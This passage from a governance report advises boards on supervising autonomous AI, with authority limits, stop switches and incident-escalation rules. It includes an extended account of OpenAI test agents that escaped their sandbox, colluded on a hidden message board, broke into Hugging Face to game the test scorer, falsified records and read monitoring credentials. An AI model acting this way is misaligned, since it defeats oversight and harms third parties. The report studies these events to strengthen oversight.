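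The guidance therefore does not cover an agent that negotiates with borrowers, but it does cover a conventional credit model that refits itself every night on the latest repayments. Even for the credit model, it offers little specific help. It treats recalibration as something a bank considers after results have strayed from what it expected, whereas a self-recalibrating model has already changed by the time anyone looks. The closest it comes to addressing this problem is a statement that the frequency of validation depends on how often and how much a model changes.

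A bank can fill the gap with a pre-approved change plan, like the furniture retailer's, that limits how far the model may adjust itself. Suppose the bank's credit model normally approves 60% of applicants. Each night's version goes live automatically if, on a fixed set of past applications, it would approve between 58% and 62% and predict defaults at least as well as the last version that people validated. Otherwise the previous version stays in use until a validator has examined the new one.

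Britain expects more of directors. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Under these principles, the board should approve the bank's framework, and the bank should name a senior manager who answers for it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would hold boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk, including the risk from generative AI and agents. CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. The board of a bank that operates in all three countries would be unwise to treat the American exclusion as permission to leave agents unsupervised.

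### Extending named supervision to autonomous AI

The law firm Katten wants to apply the brokers' model much more widely. It proposes giving a senior individual the power to pause an autonomous system, and its *When AI Runs Itself* (October 2026) compares that person to the supervisor a broker names for each of its registered salespeople. Written procedures would set out how the company monitors the system, when it refers the system's activity to a person, and who that person is. Companies would classify systems by how independently they act, rather than by use, such as lending or hiring, as most current frameworks do. A company would also need documented human approval before a model modified itself or built its successor.

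Katten's article in the National Law Review proposes that regulators ban certain conduct, such as entering other systems without authorisation or misleading supervisors, and leave each firm to show how it prevents this. Regulators then don't have to understand every technical detail, and the rules don't go out of date with each new model. Katten also credits this kind of supervision with helping financial markets absorb new technology for decades. Knight is an exception, because neither its written supervisory procedures nor its chief executive's certificate led anyone to connect the $2 million limit to the order system.

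The proposal doesn't address how much authority a system should have, or what should cause a company to increase it. Matthew Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a number, α, between 0 and 1:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference is a method the company has already validated independently. Suppose an AI system recommends ordering 1,000 towels and the company's old stock formula recommends 600. At α = 0.25 the company orders 700, and at α = 0.75 it orders 900. At α = 0 it ignores the AI system and orders 600.

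A separate governance program sets α before each decision. It weighs the expected benefit of following the AI system against several costs, including a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is how uncertain the company is about current conditions, from 0 to 1. D is how sharply its view has shifted since the last decision, and C is the loss it expects under the conditions it thinks likely. If H is 0.5, D is 0.2 and C is $10,000, the result is $6,000. If an abrupt shift in the company's view then raises D to 1, the result rises to $10,000. The program multiplies this figure by α, so uncertainty counts against the AI system only to the extent that the company relies on the system.

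The AI system's stated confidence does not directly affect α. When Dixon replayed historical market data and changed only the stated confidence, α stayed at 0.761. When he kept confidence fixed and improved the quality of the system's evidence, α rose from 0.262 to 0.761. The first result is nearly automatic, because he had designed the program to ignore confidence and held everything else constant. Ignoring stated confidence is still sound, because an agent's claim to be 95% sure is part of the output that the company is trying to check.

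Dixon also ran 500 simulations of an investment fund for each of four kinds of AI system. Average yearly growth was:

| AI system | Reference method alone | AI alone | Adjustable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile system, adjustable authority cut the fund's worst fall from about 35% to 12.5%. With the perfect system, it reduced growth by 2.8 percentage points a year compared with letting the AI decide alone. A board that wants this protection should expect lower growth in good years.

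There is little evidence that this would work in a real company. Dixon acknowledges that he hasn't tested the method on AI systems in continuous operation. In the historical replay, the fund's return relative to its risk fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero as the evidence improved and α rose. He was testing whether authority responds to evidence rather than whether the fund makes money, but directors would want to know that the extra authority had improved returns. Many decisions also can't be blended. A company can reduce an order from 1,000 towels to 700, but it has to either sign a lease or not. For decisions like the lease, it can raise or lower a limit, as companies already do with employees.

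### An authority schedule for a purchasing agent

Most companies have a document that states who may spend how much. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Australian directors, recommends the equivalent for AI agents, and "bright lines" that no agent may cross alone. Its examples include irreversible or high-value transactions and decisions with serious legal consequences.

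Suppose a group of 30 hotels spends about $40,000 a day on food, linen and cleaning supplies, and uses an agent to place the orders. Its schedule might be:

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | Who decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One order from an approved supplier | Up to $5,000 | Head of purchasing |
| All orders in one day | Up to $60,000 | Finance director |
| New supplier, payment in advance, or contract longer than three months | Nothing | Head of purchasing, with a lawyer |
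| Temporary rise in the daily limit | Nothing | Finance director, up to $80,000 for seven days |
| Permanent rise in any limit | Nothing | Audit committee |
| Stopping the agent | Stop itself | Any hotel manager or member of the purchasing team |
| Restarting the agent | Nothing | Head of purchasing, with written reasons |

The head of purchasing is the named supervisor, and a named deputy has the same powers when she is away.

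The daily limit matters more than the limit on each order. If a database fault made every hotel's stock appear to be zero, the agent might place a $5,000 order every second, each within its authority. With no daily limit, it would commit the group to $13.5 million in 45 minutes. With the limit, it would stop after 12 orders, or $60,000. Directors can judge whether the group could afford that without knowing anything about the agent's code.

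The limit has to count an order when the agent sends it rather than when the invoice arrives. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that ignored outstanding orders, so their true exposure could be larger than the figure the firm was checking. The hotels should also compare the orders the agent sends with the requests it receives. If 30 hotels have requested a total of 400 towels and the agent has ordered 4,000, software can block the next order before anyone has found the cause. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

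Once the agent reaches the daily limit, it should stay off until a person restarts it. If the limit reset at midnight, a fault that began on Friday could cost $180,000 by Sunday night.

The schedule lets many people stop the agent and very few restart it or increase its authority. Stopping it by mistake causes some inconvenience, but a hotel manager's hesitation may do the group much more harm, so the group should make clear that nobody will be blamed for a false alarm. Evans and colleagues recommend that people be able to stop an agent immediately without specialist knowledge, and that companies test this as they would any other emergency measure. At the hotels, the stop would block new orders, cancel those that suppliers have not yet shipped, and send staff a list of orders suggested by the old stock formula.

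The hotels can apply Dixon's principle to changes in the limits. They keep the old formula running in the background and compare its results with the agent's each month on prices, waste and shortages. Internal audit checks a sample of the orders. After six good months, the head of purchasing may ask the audit committee for a higher limit, but the agent's account of its performance doesn't count as evidence. After two bad months, the daily limit drops to $30,000 without a meeting, and staff place the remaining orders.

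The agent's computer access has to match the schedule. Evans and colleagues warn that an agent authorised to book travel may also have the technical access to approve expenses unless somebody restricts it. The hotels should therefore enforce the limits in the ordering system, where the agent cannot edit them.

### When the system is faster than its supervisor

Some critics think naming a supervisor for a fast system is a pretence. SiliconANGLE's *It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) calls it "a comforting fiction" that people can supervise each decision when systems make millions a second. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that keeping a person in the loop has become impossible in the situations that most need it. It proposes putting people above the loop, with other machines watching the system and translating its actions into warnings a person can act on.

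The critics are right about individual decisions. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a rate that would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. No supervisor could have reacted in time, but a limit connected to the order system could have taken effect. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists among the lessons that a system needs controls that halt it when its behaviour becomes abnormal.

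Such a control can be an ordinary program rather than another AI system. A program that adds up orders and refuses any more once the total reaches $60,000 is short enough for an auditor to read in full, and it does not change its behaviour by learning. An AI monitor may notice subtler problems, but it also needs supervision, so it should only supplement the simple limit.

Even a slow human response would have helped Knight. If the losses had grown evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have cost about $51 million instead of $460 million. The staff had time to act, but they had no instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. A named supervisor's main job is to set the limits beforehand, make sure they work, and decide when it is safe to restart.

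Automatic limits have drawbacks. A trading firm that halts halfway through a strategy may lose money on shares it had planned to offset with another trade. A limit set too low will stop the system so often that staff start raising it without thinking. The hotels' $60,000 limit is 50% above normal daily spending, and the finance director can check how often the agent reaches it.

Limits also miss slow losses. If the purchasing agent overpays by 3% on every order, it wastes $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year, without coming near its daily limit. Only someone who knows what linen should cost is likely to notice, and she may lose that knowledge if she stops buying it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that regulation can guarantee a person the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell whether intervention is needed. European data protection law already calls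 for reviewers of significant automated decisions to have the authority to overrule them and the knowledge to weigh the data. The hotels could have their purchasing staff negotiate and place every order themselves for one week each quarter. The group would lose some of the agent's savings in those weeks, but it would find out whether its staff could still do the job.

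## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in: what reached the board

A supervisor can stop a misbehaving system only after learning of the misbehaviour. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had already seen agents breaking their restrictions in late May. A committee of OpenAI's board can hold back unsafe models, but the company's public accounts of the incident do not show when the committee first heard about the behaviour in May or the break-in.

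### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data proving it had got in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) explains that the company had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' models so that it could measure what the models could do. Isolated virtual computers were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

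According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving each other messages and found ways onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

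OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

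Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper behind the test, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. The attack was reward hacking aimed at a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer never made, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

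OpenAI's summary puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online than on their interest in the scorer, though it describes both. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can lock answers away, but if agents are trying to find out how it will judge them, any system that might hold a clue becomes a target. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking for help or stopping, which addresses both behaviours.

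Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined anyway. A few refused, and some posted their objections on the board, where other agents would read them.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also falsified their own records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer but did not try to disguise their reasoning, so the investigators could see what they were doing. A company that kept only a list of each agent's actions would have been less likely to notice.

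### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
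| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
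| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The decision of 27 June is understandable, because the agents were taking a hacking test and staff expected to see activity that looked like hacking. But the responders needed to ask whether the agents were still attacking the assigned target. The agents had moved on to the company's own network.

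Communication failed on 5 July. The team that spotted the message board in May and the responders of 27 June already knew about it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' messages meant. They treated the problem as a security flaw in one service. They fixed the flaw and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

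The delay also affected what the model learned. The research model that drove the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use a message board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. Unlike a fault in ordinary software, a fault in a system that is still learning can be reinforced by training while a warning is ignored.

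Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, but it wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary of the same date that they "should have". Directors ought to know whether management means the first, which describes bad luck, or the second, which describes a failure.

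### Who had the authority to intervene

Three levels of authority sit above the staff who run OpenAI's tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges how capable new models are and whether the safeguards are adequate. It makes recommendations to the executives, who decide. The Safety and Security Committee then provides what OpenAI calls independent oversight. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

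When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, its four leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI later made it an independent body led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder's list of its members did not include Altman.

By late 2025 the committee had four members and the authority to halt the release of any system it found unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). That October, as it reorganised its business, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and promised to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the for-profit company's board. The California agreement lets him attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

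These powers are considerable, but they are poorly suited to the July incident. A power over releases applies when a company is about to offer a model to customers, but the research model was never going to be offered to customers, and the harm happened during testing. Kolter's right to information is also limited, because he can see what the company's board receives, and management decides much of that. If nobody told that board about the events of 27 June, he could not have learned of them from its papers.

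The committee's remit extends beyond releases. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described it as covering safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. It did so when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was appointed to the committee. The committee therefore had grounds to ask about internal tests, if it knew there was something to ask about.

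OpenAI has said little publicly about the committee's role in the summer's events. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance, and that response teams reported regularly to executives. The timeline in OpenAI's summary has 16 entries, and none records a report to a director.

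Several facts that would show whether the committee worked are therefore unknown, including when it first heard of the incident, whether anyone consulted it before tests resumed on 7 July, and whether it approved the later pauses and restarts or was only told about them. The online profile *Who Is Zico Kolter* reports that Kolter has previously declined to say whether the committee has ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality. Confidentiality is reasonable for the technical details of an unreleased model but harder to justify for the date of a meeting.

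### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's response after 20 July was substantial. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model and models derived from it. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, and paused some work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

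On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The smaller runs may have been nearly finished by 26 August, but a committee overseeing the restart should still have a record of what missing evidence arrived in those two days.

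On 1 September Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability under its safety rules, for reasons given in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A limited release followed. Later that month OpenAI temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models after further security concerns. News that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, came on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

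Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said that the new model was less prone to laziness but fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Shelving a release protects customers, but after July the question of internal testing is more important, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

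The attorneys general wanted somebody to be able to make this kind of decision. It shows that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons, at least for one model. But the press coverage quotes an executive, so the decision could equally reflect careful management or a committee using its power, a difference that will matter when the two disagree.

### Telling the people affected

A company has to report an incident to the outside organisations affected as well as to its own board. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, nine days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

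The incidents that OpenAI has since admitted include breaches of an Australian healthcare statistics site and US government websites, and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to ITPro. A government needs to hear about a breach quickly even if the agents took nothing of value, because only the government can check what else the same login or flaw would have opened. It may also not know that a breach has happened. Hugging Face had an experienced security team that could reconstruct the attack for itself, but an office that publishes health statistics may not have one.

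OpenAI's planned rules make somebody responsible for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide whether and when to notify them. Delays can happen without bad intent, because engineers want to be certain before they alarm anyone and lawyers want to see the wording. A board should therefore set a deadline for notification, counted from the first credible evidence, and let the company correct its account later.

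### Whether the controls worked

On one reading, OpenAI's controls worked, though late. Its monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Within about a day, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. They told Hugging Face at once and the public the day after. They then shut down the model and accepted long delays to valuable research. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

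The other reading is that outsiders gave the warning the board should have had from its own company. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm. The alarm went off because agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. An alarm this late may not go off at all next time, because agents that already hold its credentials could try to switch it off.

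The dates support the first reading from 19 July onwards and the second for the seven weeks before that. Hugging Face's announcement did not by itself lead OpenAI to its own agents, so it is too simple to say that outsiders caught them. But OpenAI had the evidence internally from May, and at least two teams had part of it. That evidence should have reached senior people and, through them, the board.

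OpenAI argues that better monitoring will close the gap. Its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it refined the monitors with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate may be optimistic. More importantly, staff did receive an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses this, responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

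The rule reverses the burden of proof and would probably have stopped the test in June if staff had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also drawing up triggers based on severity and deciding who may approve a restart. Its published outline covers teams and executives but not which incidents must go to the Safety and Security Committee.

Wolfe-Pereira, a commentator quoted in Governance Intelligence, goes further and blames a model of governance that treats AI systems as tools a company can control with documents, fixed settings and occasional reviews. His criticism fits the release-based committee well. The same article also shows why directors need first-hand evidence. It reports that OpenAI contained the problem before it affected production systems, but the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems.

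### Investigations from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI has yet published an examination of how the warnings were passed on. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and not the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their findings.

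Politicians have asked about the decisions themselves. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also demanded internal communications and complained that the outside investigators had seen too little (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August.

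The pressure is likely to continue. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their plans cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Directors may have to answer questions under oath about when their board learned of an incident, even if the board has not yet established the date.

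### What must reach a board, and how fast

Ranking incidents by the damage done, as most companies do, works poorly for agents because the early signs of trouble often do no damage. For example, a travel insurer's agent that checks medical bills might be unable to obtain one, find a hospital password in a customer's e-mail and use it to fetch the bill. The insurer would pay the right amount, the customer would be happy and the average handling time would fall, so the incident would rank at the bottom. But the agent would have entered a hospital's records without permission, and it might do so again.

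The insurer's board could rank incidents by the boundary that the agent crossed:

| What the agent did | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to exceed its permissions, and a control stopped it | Head of security | One working day |
| Exceeded its permissions inside the company | Chief executive and chair of the risk committee | 24 hours |
| Entered another organisation's system | The same people, and that organisation | 24 hours from the first credible evidence |
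| Crossed a similar boundary again after a repair | The whole risk committee | Before the agent restarts |

Under the second row, OpenAI would have reported the forbidden internet access of late May to a director within a day, and the findings of 5 July to the same director before tests resumed on 7 July. The director might have accepted the restart but, unlike the leaders handling the July incident, would have had the May, June and July reports together.

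Under such a rule, blocked attempts, which could number thousands a month, stay with the security team, and the committee sees only the monthly total. Directors should therefore not receive the mass of trivial reports that managers may fear. Actual crossings should be rare, and if the insurer has 20 a month, the problem is the crossings themselves rather than the number of reports.

The rule also needs a second route, in case the first person to hear decides the matter is unimportant. The insurer's head of security and its internal auditors should be able to phone the committee's chair without asking the chief executive. Twice a year, internal audit can check both routes for delays by planting a harmless unauthorised login on a Friday evening and timing how long the news takes to reach the chair.

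## Anthropic: a company whose system helps to build its successor

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Anthropic's board has to oversee an even earlier stage, because Claude now does part of the research that produces its successor. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research.

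### What Claude does in Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The article also describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the work to confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the best ones scored too high for the test to distinguish them.

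Writing code is only part of research, since people may still choose the question, design the experiment and decide what the result means. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic presented its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover the whole job and sorts research work into levels of automation. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

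Leading does not mean working alone, and the 26% does not measure how closely people supervised. Supervision could mean that an engineer checked every step or only glanced at the final result.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might credit itself with a project that an engineer had mostly planned, or miss a decision that people made in a meeting. Small errors of this kind couldn't turn 1% into 26%, so the increase is probably real. A board that wanted to rely on the exact figure would need people to rate a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's answers.

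### Why a quarter of the work need not double the pace

The threshold that Anthropic says it has met concerns speed, not the share of work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk in force since 8 July, sets this threshold. A company meets it if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI is improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, so that further acceleration looks likely.

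Doubling the overall rate of progress takes more than doubling the speed of research on algorithms. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. If AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress but the company can't get extra computers, algorithms become nine times as efficient while computing power still only triples. The year's improvement is then 3 × 9 = 27, which is a year and a half of normal progress and well short of the threshold.

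The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor guide to the time it saves. If Claude instantly does 26 days' worth of a 100-day project, the project still takes 74 days, so it runs about 35% faster. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger, but a rise to 26% doesn't imply a doubling of speed.

Anthropic issued two documents in November that differ on whether the threshold has been met. The system card (a safety report on a single model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes that this model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day's amendment to the company's share prospectus reports that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Both can be true, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because one concerns a single model and the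 other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

The same month, METR, the outside evaluator that examined OpenAI's agents, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR was comparing actual progress with what would have happened without AI, it was measuring something different from the policy's threshold. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate because the easy ideas had run out, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace without making it any faster than before. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July, it decided that such a case would not count, because nothing in it suggests further acceleration.

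Directors who hear that research is "twice as fast" should ask what baseline that is measured against. They should also expect the answer to come late, because Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Who decides, and who is only told

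Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of Delaware company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a wider public purpose. This form allows directors to put the public first but doesn't make them answer to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges. The company therefore set up a trust to choose some of its directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company.

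The trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can also remove the directors it elects (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the share classes in detail). The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the group holding that share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

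Outside investors cannot outvote either the trust or the founders. This protects a board that wants to slow down from shareholders who don't, but not from founders who want to speed up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

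The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. However, the safety policy gives its tasks to the whole board and does not mention the committee.

Most decisions under the policy belong to two executives, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models' dangers and its safeguards. The two executives approve the report and decide on any training or release plans that follow from it. The directors and trustees have these roles:

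| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Told after approval | Told after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Must approve | Consulted |
| Choice of external reviewer | Consulted | Must approve |
| Extra external review | No stated role | Can require it |
| Staff reports of possible breaches | Told quarterly, and promptly if a serious one is confirmed | No stated role |

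The second row is the most important. Anthropic may decide that its models pose a high risk in absolute terms but add little to the danger that rivals' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the directors and the trustees must consent. This requirement is sensible because executives under competitive pressure will find it easy to believe the argument that "others are doing it too".

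But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major part. The policy makes the scaling officer responsible for questions of interpretation, so one of the two executives who would need the board's consent also has a say in whether they need it. A board could avoid this problem by requiring its own approval for every report on a model that has passed the research threshold, whatever argument management uses.

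The policy goes further in one respect than a power over releases, like the one OpenAI's committee holds, because Risk Reports must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This includes any model doing large-scale research autonomously. If the company finds between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of the finding, even if the model started work earlier.

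### The pledge that version 3 dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

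The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are mainly to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. Some goals are specific enough to check. In February, for example, the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October. If it had missed the goal, it would have had to explain why, but not to pause.

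Anthropic says it made the change because catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

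Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy was never as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have got a different impression.

Critics reply that Anthropic encouraged the impression. In a discussion of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject and told him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people made important decisions based on promises that Anthropic then broke. Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it all the more worrying, because the pledge lasted only until it became a disadvantage.

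Kaplan's argument would be stronger if Anthropic had faced the choice he describes. But the company writes that the situation in which it pauses and careless rivals race ahead "has not yet arisen", and that it wanted to prepare for that situation. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let the board suspend it and publish the reasons when the situation arose. The counterargument is that a pledge everybody expects the company to suspend is worth little, and that dropping it early is more honest.

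The current policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both concern models that have passed the research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

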